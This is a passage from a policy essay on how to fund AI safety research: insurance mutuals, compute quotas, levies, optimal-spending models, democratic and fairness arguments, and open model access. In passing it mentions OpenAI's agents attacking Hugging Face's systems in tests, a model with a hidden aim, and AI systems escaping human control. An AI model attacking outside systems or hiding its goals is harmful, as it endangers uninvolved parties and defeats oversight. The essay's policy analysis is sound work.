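| Required spending | Developers | Developers, within rules | Developers can relabel other work as safety |
| A levy | Developers or buyers of chips | A public funder | It may also fall on harmless uses |
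| A joint industry fund | Member companies | The members | Other companies can free ride |

In every case except general taxation, developers will pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices or worse service. Shareholders and employees may bear the rest.

Liability gives a developer a reason to avoid harming outsiders, but it does not deal with spillovers between developers. Suppose a £4 million project would cut the expected damage from accidents by £10 million, spread evenly across the systems of five developers. Even if courts made each developer pay for all the damage it caused, a developer that funded the project alone would save only £2 million. The other four would copy the results and save £8 million between them.

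A single insurer that covered all five developers would have a reason to fund the project, because it would expect to pay £10 million less in claims. The project would cost £800,000 per developer. If five insurers each covered one developer, none of them would fund it alone.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes an arrangement of this kind. He argues that AI companies do too little safety research partly because of research spillovers and high upfront costs. He wants governments to make insurance against catastrophic accidents compulsory in a way that encourages the main developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, since it would then be insuring itself.

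Insurance can also make developers less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can respond by charging riskier developers more, making them pay part of each loss, inspecting their work or refusing to cover them. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when such efforts outweigh the moral hazard. He acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund his research.

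The insurer's incentive to fund research depends on how much of the damage it would have to pay for. If policy limits meant it covered only 30 per cent, the £4 million project would save it only £3 million, so it would turn the project down. Insurance gives no incentive to prevent human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Some safety research would therefore remain underfunded even with a well-designed mutual, including the research that matters most to people who fear the worst outcomes.

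### Required spending and levies

A government could instead require developers to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists several precedents. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning very advanced AI. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers.

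Such rules are hard to enforce. Safety research overlaps with capability research, so a developer could meet a quota by relabelling work it already does to improve its products. Regulators can measure how much computing power a company has more easily than they can judge what the company uses it for.

Gan models the downsides of a quota. In his reference case, a developer uses 50 per cent of its computing power to make its AI more capable, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety research. If the extra computing power for safety comes from the share used to serve customers, they get less service now. If it comes from capability research, better models arrive later, and the developer must wait longer to finish that research and use its computing power for something else.

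Whether safety research should take its computing power from customers or from capability research depends on whether customers could use the computing power as soon as it became available. If they could, delay sacrifices a lot of value, and the computing power for safety research should normally come from customers. If they could not, it should come from capability research as well. But Gan also finds that when more than 64 per cent of computing power goes to research, taking it from capability research sacrifices less in either case. According to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

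At Gan's baseline budget, customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months when AI advances fastest. Using the computing power for safety research cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. Gan took the starting probabilities from a scenario, so they are not forecasts. A quota could be worth the lost services if safety research works about as well as he assumes.

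A levy would make the industry pay for research while a public funder chose which research to support. Fox notes that investors put $131.5 billion into AI start-ups in 2024. A 1 per cent levy on that sum would have raised $1.3 billion, more than three times his upper estimate of world spending on alignment. The government could also tax the chips used to train and run AI systems, but that tax would also fall on users such as hospitals that analyse scans.

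Unlike a grant from general taxation, a levy discourages the activity that creates the risk. It also prevents the free riding that weakens a voluntary industry fund. But one country's levy will miss foreign developers unless they do business there, and companies may move their data centres to avoid it. With general taxation, a government can start funding research before it has agreed on whom to charge.

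The argument from underprovision therefore supports collective funding more strongly than it supports general taxation. If a government can collect a levy cheaply, it can pay for the same research grants without using other taxpayers' money.

### How much to spend

The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate the best amount. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a person who divides an income $y$ between consumption and an amount $x$ spent on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

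$$u(y-x) + \bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\beta V$$

where $u$ is the benefit of consumption, $\delta(x)$ is the probability of extinction after the spending, $V$ is the value of life after the danger has passed, and $\beta$ discounts that value because it lies in the future. The person should keep spending until another pound does as much good through consumption as through reducing the risk.

The result depends on how well spending works. Jones's assumption about this can be written as

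$$\delta = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi(1-\xi)^{sT}\right]$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk with no spending, $\varphi$ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, $s$ is the share of GDP spent each year, and $T$ is the number of years before the danger arrives. The last parameter, $\xi$, is the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on the problem.

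In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk from a danger ten years away. Spending could remove up to half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values an American life at $10 million, a figure US agencies use for safety rules. This is about 180 times average annual consumption, or roughly 120 times after allowing for the ten-year wait. His calculation gives no weight to future generations.

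He concludes that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Spending could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
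| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective research can justify a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 per cent of the removable risk, society should spend less than in the baseline, because it needs less money to remove most of that risk. If spending is ineffective enough, the best amount is zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions and found that the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP but was zero in a third of them. In the published version, he still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered.

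These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years' income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. If the rest of someone's life is worth 120 years' consumption, that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years' income. The discrepancy seems to arise because Jones measures income by the decade when he sets the effectiveness of spending but by the year when he values a life.

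With the same unit in both places, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and spending 15.8 per cent of GDP is right if the risk is 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A risk of 5 per cent would justify spending 8.3 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, but these estimates were not specifically for the next ten years. The case for spending a large share of GDP therefore depends on accepting estimates like these or on giving weight to future generations.

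Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similarly large figure by a different method. It finds that even at a risk of about 1 per cent, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it, and concludes that the world invests far too little in safety research. But this figure is for removing the risk completely, so it is an upper limit on sensible spending. The right amount could be much lower if the money removes only a little of the risk.

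Defending a budget of the size governments now consider requires neither calculation. At $10 million a life, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth about $3.4 billion to the 340 million people in the United States. A $100 million research programme would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the risk by one in 34 million. That reduction seems small, but nobody can measure whether a programme has achieved it, and research that speeds up dangerous AI could raise the risk by more. Jones's model covers all spending that reduces the risk, so even a correct total would not show how much should go to research. Jones leaves open who should pay, though he asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

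### Whether public funders can choose well

Some people in the field think government funding for alignment would be worse than no funding at all. Their main worry is that a large grant programme would help bad research succeed, which could damage even the research it does not fund. If weak papers fill the conferences and newcomers learn from them, good researchers will have trouble finding one another, and officials will no longer be able to tell which experts to trust.

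Others reply that more money and more secure jobs will bring more people to the problem, whoever pays. They point to French mathematics, which relies heavily on permanent public posts and has won nearly as many Fields medals as the much larger United States. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line. An alignment paper may contain a correct proof about an imaginary system that has little in common with real AI, and that problem is much harder to detect than an error in the proof.

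Private funders have the same difficulty, so the objection holds only if there is reason to think they judge better. A philanthropist can back an unpopular idea without defending the decision to a parliament, but can also stop funding it quickly. Developers know their own systems well but have reasons to prefer research that helps their products. A mixture of funders is therefore safer than a single kind.

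Some alignment research has a clear measure of success. When Anthropic had teams look for a model's hidden aim, for example, it was clear which teams had found it. A public funder could judge such work fairly well, but companies already have reasons to pay for it. The research least likely to happen without public money, such as attempts to design provably safe kinds of AI, is also the hardest to assess.

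A funder can limit the damage from bad ideas by giving small grants to several competing approaches, and larger ones only after independent researchers have tried to find fault with the results. This is slower than choosing one approach at the start, and critics may still disagree about which results count, but wasting a £50,000 grant on a bad idea does less harm than building an institute around it.

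### Computing power, model access and automated research

Outside researchers may know what to study but lack the computing power or access to do it. According to DIGIT, the Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at its launch. Spread equally over 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each, enough for many experiments on small models but not for training a leading one. Mathematical work needs little computing power, but some questions, such as why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, require access to a company's own systems.

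Governments can negotiate that access more easily than universities can. AISI says it has priority access to top models. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will each provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and other help to a planned British laboratory for AI and biosecurity. The companies are contributing services, not cash, and they set the prices of their own models, so the support may cost them much less than the combined £200 million.

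This help also makes public research dependent on companies that the researchers may need to criticise. Researchers cannot use a grant to buy access that a developer refuses to sell. A law requiring developers to give qualified researchers access could therefore help some projects more than a larger budget would, at little cost to the taxpayer.

AI systems may soon change how much research a given sum can buy. Fox expects developers to use them increasingly to automate AI research, and developers could use them to automate alignment research too. If AI agents cut the cost of a safety project from £4 million to £1.5 million, a developer that gains £2 million from it will pay for it without a grant. More ambitious projects would also become affordable, and some of those would still benefit outsiders more than the developer.

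Automation would also make it harder to choose good work. If an expert needs a month to check a finding, ten experts can check 120 a year, however many the agents produce. The agents might also be unreliable in the same ways that the research is meant to detect. Public money might then do more good paying for independent checking and computing power than paying more researchers to write papers. The leading developers would probably have the best research agents first, which makes access to models even more important.

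### Spending on resilience instead

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence argues that hopes for a technical solution are misplaced. People disagree about what they want from AI, he writes, and AI may itself change what they want. Even with an agreed aim, he adds, no general method can guarantee that a complex system will pursue it in every situation. He cites proofs that checking such properties can be impossible or take an impractical amount of computing.

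His strongest argument is about AI systems working together. In one experiment he describes, groups of AI agents built from models trained to follow a set of ethical principles met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethics. He concludes that making each system safe does not make the group, or the society that uses it, safe. He wants governments to invest now in institutions that can withstand harm from AI, rather than wait for a solution to alignment that may never come.

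The lack of a guarantee is a weak reason to stop funding alignment, however. Suppose a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a year, so that it fails about a thousand times a year. Research that makes failures ten times rarer would prevent about 900 of them, even though nobody could promise that the remaining hundred would be harmless. Fox adds that if a serious effort to solve alignment failed, governments would have learned something important about whether to allow more powerful systems.

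Großmann himself says alignment research has value and should complement other measures. His argument is a reason not to spend the whole budget on it, and Britain's October plan does not. Of the £415 million it gives to four security programmes, £295 million goes to cyber defence and biosecurity, including £65 million to track dangerous pathogens and develop medical countermeasures. AISI has also funded 20 projects on how society can cope with failures of AI in areas such as finance, health care and energy.

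Much of this resilience is a public good in the allocative sense too, since early warning of an epidemic protects people who did not pay for it. It would be useful even if fears about AI prove exaggerated, because the same warning system would detect a natural outbreak. Alignment research is more useful when an AI system could do serious damage before anyone had time to respond.

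## Fairness and democracy as grounds for funding research

A government can also fund research because it owes its citizens the results, or because voters want the research, regardless of its economic value. People made both arguments about science long before AI became a concern.

### Bush's promise

In November 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the engineer Vannevar Bush, who directed America's wartime research office, how the government could support science in peacetime. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) recommended a new agency to fund basic research in universities and research institutes. He promised better health, more jobs, a higher standard of living and stronger defences. He wrote that penicillin had saved countless wounded soldiers, and that in 1939 millions of people worked in industries, such as radio and plastics, that had not existed at the end of the First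 World War.

Bush presented these as benefits for the whole nation. He also wanted the government to pay for scholarships, because every part of the population had talented children but few from poor families went on to higher education.

The public would pay for all this but have little say in it. The agency would answer to the President and Congress, while universities would keep control of their policies, staff and methods. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *Justifying Public Funding for Science* (2018) that Bush never showed that scientists who followed their curiosity would produce the benefits he promised. He had no evidence for it, because nobody had funded basic research on that scale before.

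The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that officials should let scientists divide the money. He compared science to a jigsaw puzzle in which each scientist watches the others and adds a piece when a gap appears, so only people close to the puzzle can tell which piece might fit next. Thomas Kuhn undermined this picture in 1962 by arguing that scientists usually work within a shared framework, which he called a paradigm, and resist ideas that threaten it. The people in his examples who overturned a paradigm, such as Copernicus and Newton, did so before professional bodies had the means to stop them. Pamuk worries that modern scientists can defend a paradigm simply by refusing grants to its critics.

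### Consent and majority vote

Bush took it for granted that Americans wanted the benefits on his list. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) considered what a state may do when its citizens want different things. He separated spending that justice requires from spending that citizens may choose. Justice requires a state to protect equal liberties and fair opportunities, and to arrange inequalities so that they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, a rule he called the difference principle. Everyone has to help pay for these requirements.

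Rawls put most science, like opera, in the optional category. A separate representative body, the "exchange branch", would decide whether to fund it, using a rule that the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed in 1896. Each proposal must include a way to divide the cost and passes only if everyone, or nearly everyone, agrees. Wicksell reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the tax will leave everyone better off, so a project for which no such division exists is a waste of money.

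Suppose farmers, hospital patients and sailors are groups of equal size, and they vote on a research institute that costs £90 million. The farmers value its work at £60 million, the patients at £40 million and the sailors at nothing. The sailors would reject a tax of £30 million on each group, but everyone could accept £54 million from the farmers, £36 million from the patients and nothing from the sailors. If the farmers and patients valued the work at only £35 million each, no way of dividing the cost would be acceptable to everyone.

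Rawls thought that forcing the sailors to pay would be as wrong as making them reimburse the farmers for their private expenses. This would be true even if the institute's work were valuable in itself, although citizens who believed it was could tax themselves to support it. He made an exception for research that helps to secure equal liberties and serves the long-term interests of the least advantaged.

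Rawls acknowledged that the rule is sound only if the existing distribution of wealth is just, since it lets people veto any loss of what they already have. He also accepted that people may hide what a project is worth to them. Pamuk points out that such free riding would lead the exchange branch to fund too little.

In later books, Rawls wrote that once a society has met the demands of justice, a majority may vote to devote large resources to "grand projects in art and science". Pamuk compares this with the philosopher Brian Barry's view that a fair vote could justify taxing the losers. People who help pay for their neighbours' projects can expect their neighbours to help pay for theirs at other times.

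Suppose the farmers, patients and sailors vote on three institutes. Each institute costs every group £30 million and benefits all but one group, a different one each time. If each group gains £60 million from one institute and £40 million from another, all three institutes pass by two votes to one, and every group pays £90 million in total for £100 million of benefits. If each group instead gains only £35 million from each of two institutes, all three still pass, but every group pays £90 million for £70 million of benefits. Majority voting can therefore fund both worthwhile and wasteful research that a unanimity rule would have blocked. Barry's defence also fails for a group that loses every vote.

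Voters may also turn against science. In 2011 Fox News mocked a study that put shrimp on a treadmill, and in 2013 it asked whether a federally funded study of duck genitalia was an appropriate use of taxpayers' money. The scientists replied that the health of marine animals affects the safety of seafood, and that basic research needs public support. If a majority is not persuaded, under Rawls's later view it has no duty to keep paying.

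### What a democracy needs to know

Pamuk argues that Bush and Rawls both overlooked science's role in politics. People who dislike opera can ignore it, but a finding about climate change affects even people who never wanted the research, because it influences which policies seem reasonable.

Officials need research to choose policies that work. For example, they cannot decide what to do about smoking without knowing whether it causes cancer. A dictatorship needs such knowledge too, but a democracy has a further reason to fund research. Its citizens need expertise independent of the state to hold officials to account on technical matters.

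Research also affects which problems governments notice and what they can do about them. Climate scientists concentrated at first on causes and predictions, and funding for research on adaptation lagged for many years. This left governments with fewer ways to respond to the problem the scientists had found.

Pamuk concludes that states sometimes have a duty to fund research, because a duty to do something brings with it a duty to do whatever is a means to it. A state that owes help to the victims of climate disasters may have to fund climate research, and one that owes treatment to people with a rare disease may have to fund the search for a cure. She accepts that it will often be unclear whether a line of research will produce the knowledge the state needs. Her principle leaves open who should do the research. If another country has already found the cure, a state can meet its duty by buying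 the drug.

She would let voters set broad priorities, such as how much to spend on medicine and on space, and would generally trust scientists to judge the quality of proposals. But a funder also shapes policy when it chooses among approaches within a field, so she wants safeguards for dissent. A funder could reserve money for unconventional ideas, put experts from other fields on its committees, or hold a lottery among proposals that pass a quality threshold. If private funders favour research that helps particular groups or industries, public money may be needed to restore the balance.

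### Who gains from public science

Barry Bozeman, who teaches science policy, argues in his 2020 essay *Public Value Science* (Issues in Science and Technology) that Bush's promise has failed. New technology destroys some jobs, often those of people who struggle to find new ones. It raises the value of companies, but about 45 per cent of Americans own no shares. It also leads to products that poor people cannot afford, such as an artificial retina that costs more than $100,000.

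Bozeman reports that between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy rose by more than two years for the richest 5 per cent of Americans and hardly at all for the poorest 5 per cent. This is weak evidence against medical research because, as he admits, smoking and diet also differ between rich and poor. His point about priorities is stronger. Public spending on the genetics of cancer and possible treatments is more than 100 times public spending on its environmental causes. A family without insurance may never receive a new treatment, but it would breathe cleaner air if research led to less pollution.

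Even so, poorer people can gain from research that mostly benefits the rich. Suppose a £100 million programme is worth £150 million to the richer half of the population and £30 million to the poorer half. The poorer half ends up £10 million ahead if it pays £20 million of the tax, but £10 million behind if it pays £40 million. Bozeman's argument therefore needs evidence about who pays as well as who benefits. Rawls's difference principle sets a higher standard, because under it a programme that leaves the poor £10 million ahead is hard to defend if the same money could have done much more for them.

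Bozeman wants funders to check whether programmes that promise social benefits deliver them. He also wants more scientists from poor families and more public participation in science. In his survey of 1,714 academic researchers, 63 per cent did not agree that a project's potential to improve lives should count for more than the scientist's curiosity. If he is right about who benefits now, giving scientists more money and letting them decide what to study is unlikely to change that.

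### From science to AI safety

Under Wicksell's rule, people who think the dangers of AI are imaginary could refuse to pay for safety research, and so could anyone who pretended to agree with them. Under majority rule, voters could fund the research despite these objections, but they could also vote to stop funding it.

Rawls offers one reason to treat some safety research as a requirement of justice. He held that each generation has a duty to keep just institutions intact for the next. If AI could destroy those institutions, funding research to prevent this would be part of that duty, unlike funding an opera house. But he thought it impossible, at least for now, to say precisely how much each generation must save for the next, so we can't use his argument to set a research budget.

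Pamuk's reasons also apply to AI. A government cannot regulate advanced systems sensibly without knowing what they can do, which is a good reason to fund an institute that tests them. That institute will do less to help citizens check the government, because it is part of the government and may keep its findings secret. The need for public accountability better supports giving grants to researchers whom neither ministers nor AI companies control, and publishing their work.

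The research governments fund now will also limit what they can do later. If a state pays only for alignment research, it may have no tested plan for keeping hospitals open when an AI system fails. Voters could reasonably ask for both alignment research and research on coping with such failures, even if most AI researchers preferred one.

### A claim to protection

These democratic reasons say little about who gains from AI and who is in danger. A redistributive argument for safety research starts from that difference:

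1. AI exposes people to risks that they did not choose.
2. Some of them gain little from AI.
3. It is unfair to leave them unprotected while others profit from the risk.
4. Protecting them requires safety research.
5. The state must therefore see that the research happens, and pay for it if necessary.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the tests that led to the breach of its systems. A system that escaped human control could harm people who had never used AI.

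The second premise is true of some people, but it is hard to know how many. Suppose AI gives everyone an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death each year. If a life is valued at $10 million, this risk costs each person $1,000 a year. An investor who makes $50,000 a year from AI shares still gains far more than she loses. A cleaner who saves $100 a year through cheaper services has a net loss of $900. But people may also benefit without noticing. A farmer who has never used a chatbot might survive a storm because a forecaster used AI to predict it.

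The example also shows a difficulty with the third premise. If safety research halves the risk, the investor and the cleaner each gain $500, and the cleaner is still $400 behind. Someone who cared only about the division of gains could tax the investor and give the cleaner $900 instead. Someone who prefers research must think that money does not settle her complaint. That is plausible if she could die and nobody asked for her consent, but less plausible if she could lose only a little money that the company could repay.

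Margaret Kohn's view that people who profit from growth owe something to those who bear its burdens would support either remedy. K. Sabeel Rahman's objection to unchecked power over necessities suggests a need for public control of developers, which neither the research nor the $900 would provide.

The fourth premise holds only in some cases. A regulator that stopped a dangerous system from running would protect the cleaner even if nobody had found a new way to make the system safe. But the regulator would have to recognise the danger, so the argument most strongly supports research on testing. It supports research on making the system safe if society has good reason to use the system anyway, or if nobody can stop its developer from running it.

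### Who should pay

The state can have a duty to guarantee protection without having to pay for it from general taxes. If a factory leaks poison into a river, the government should protect the people downstream and make the owner pay. AI developers create the risks and hope to profit from them, so in fairness they have a stronger duty to pay than the cleaner does. A levy on developers fits this argument better than a tax on everyone.

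General taxation can still be a fair second choice. Developers may be abroad, out of money or able to delay a levy for years, and people remain in danger in the meantime. A $100 million programme would cost about 30 cents per person in the United States. If richer people paid more than that, the cleaner would pay less and have little reason to object.

The argument is harder to make for a cleaner in a country that has no AI developers. Her own government owes her protection but may be unable to pay for the research, and the developers' governments, which can afford it, may feel they owe her nothing. Rawls worked out his principles for a single society, so the argument needs another premise to cover her. The most promising one is that a country that lets its companies endanger foreigners has a duty to protect them, as it would if those companies polluted a river that crossed the border.

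Grants for safety research may also help wealthy companies. The £4 million project, for example, would spare outsiders £8 million of expected harm but its developer only £2 million, so the developer will not fund it alone. If taxpayers outside the company pay the whole bill, they gain a net £4 million and the developer gains £2 million without paying anything. If the government makes the developer pay £2 million and these taxpayers cover the rest, they gain a net £6 million and the developer breaks even.

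Some benefit to shareholders is therefore a good reason to ask the company to contribute, but not to leave outsiders in danger. The objection is much stronger if the research would improve the product enough that the company would have done the work anyway, because the grant would then give it £4 million of other people's money.

### Whose harms count for more

Some harms from AI fall mainly on people who are already badly off. *Why Should the National R&D Strategy Prioritize Diffusion Over Innovation?*, from the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) at Princeton University, summarises comments sent to the US government in 2025 and gives the example of gig workers, who are paid by the job. They face wage discrimination and opaque pay when companies impose AI tools on them.

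A redistributive argument gives research on such harms extra weight. Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. The first would prevent £60 million of expected losses from AI systems that escape human control, spread evenly across the population. The second would prevent £30 million of losses from software that wrongly refuses benefits to poor families. If $w$ is the weight on a loss to a poor family and the average weight is 1, the second project is better when

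$$30w > 60, \quad \text{so} \quad w > 2.$$

Many people would accept a weight of more than 2. If the first project would prevent £600 million of losses, the weight would have to exceed 20, which is much harder to defend. The argument can therefore justify putting research on harms to poorer groups ahead of work on loss of control when the expected losses are of similar size, but not always. The comparison is also less certain than the formula makes it look, because nobody can observe how likely a catastrophe was in the way that officials can count wrongly refused claims.

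A concern for fair shares also affects how a funder measures the losses. Suppose one project spares 100,000 people in a rich country a one-in-10,000 chance of death, and another does the same for 500,000 people in a poor country. If people in the first group would pay $1,000 each and people in the second only $50 each, the allocative value is $100 million for the first project and $25 million for the second. But the first project would save 10 lives on average, and the second would save 50. Someone who thinks everyone has an equal claim to protection should choose the second.

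This conflict largely disappears for a disaster that would kill everyone, since reducing that risk protects rich and poor alike. It remains for smaller disasters, because richer people can often protect themselves. A bank can hire experts to repair its systems after an attack by AI agents, while a public clinic may have to close. Research on cheap defences for the clinic would address the concerns of both people who worry about poverty and people who worry about loss of control.

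### AI itself as a public good

Politicians also apply the phrase "public good" to AI itself. In July 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years, and offered 30 countries an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

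The day before his speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The first signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that none of them belonged to the G7 group of rich democracies or the European Union. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, linked the new body to making AI "an international public good that benefits all".

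These are mostly public goods in the redistributive sense. Only one person can fill a training place, and China can decide which countries use its weather system. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official made a similar claim at WAICO's first summit, calling for fair and affordable access to AI models and computing power for all countries.

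Part of WAICO's work is closer to the allocative sense of "public good". Its functions include harmonising technical standards, according to RCC, an association of communications authorities mainly from former Soviet states. Any number of countries can follow a published standard, and a good safety standard would also protect people in countries that never joined WAICO.

China has political reasons to promise access. The Straits Times' *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* describes China's effort to look like a more reliable partner than the United States. It also cites a Reuters report from the same month that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If China limited access, those models would not be public goods in either sense, because China could exclude other countries and would choose to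 do so.

A separate campaign wants governments to build AI for their own citizens. The Public AI Network (2024) proposes "public AI" that everyone can use free or at cost, with public control and permanent funding so that no company can take it over. The network compares public AI to libraries, electricity grids and the BBC. It expects today's cheap AI services to become worse or more expensive once customers depend on them, as happened with other digital platforms. It also calls for public computing centres and datasets to help small companies and community groups build their own systems.

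Computing time, unlike a public dataset, is rival, and the main reason to share it is that people without much money should be able to take part. A government could accept that reason, provide AI to every household, and still underfund safety research.

### When wider access makes AI safer

Some supporters of shared computing think it would also reduce the dangers of AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, a July 2026 essay, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski calls for a "research commons" with leading researchers, advanced models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. Governments, charities and companies would pay for it. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. The commons could never match the largest companies' budgets, but he thinks scarcity might lead its researchers to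 alignment methods those companies overlook.

Researchers at Princeton's CITP want the US government to pay for computing power that universities can use to study open models, which anyone can download. They argue that outsiders can examine the inner workings of open models but not those of closed ones. Companies also withdraw old closed models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used them.

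Such access is clearly useful for safety research, but releasing a powerful model differs from publishing the findings of an air crash investigation. A developer that lets anyone download the model gives away the system itself, not just information about it, and cannot take it back. Konwinski accepts that more capable systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he does not want unconditional openness.

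The balance depends on how much damage a model could do and how many people can use it without supervision. Suppose giving a model to 1,000 researchers would produce safety findings worth £100 million, and releasing it to 10 million people would raise their value to £150 million. Suppose also that each user has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it. The net gains below exclude the model's value for everyday tasks.

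| Damage from each misuse | 1,000 researchers | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £100 million | £140 million |
| £1 billion | £99 million | −£9.85 billion |

A full release is better for the weaker model but disastrous for the stronger one. The research benefit levels off because few of the 10 million users can do safety research, while expected misuse keeps growing with the number of users. The table assumes that the 1,000 researchers are no more trustworthy than anyone else, so checking them first would make restricted access even safer.

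Fair access conflicts with safety only if everyone needs the same kind of access. A public service could let millions of people ask a strong model questions while keeping its weights private and blocking dangerous requests. Researchers could study the weights in a secure public computing centre. The service would still carry some risk because people find ways around safeguards, but its operator could fix the safeguards or shut the service down.

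Shared computing power needs its own rules, because researchers can use the same chips to test a dangerous model or to train a more capable one. If a government wants its computing centre to reduce risk, it has to reserve time for safety work and check how people use the rest. Training programmes like those Xi promised could likewise help officials in poorer countries recognise an unsafe system before a hospital or power company installs it, or they could simply help more organisations adopt AI before anyone there knows how to test it.
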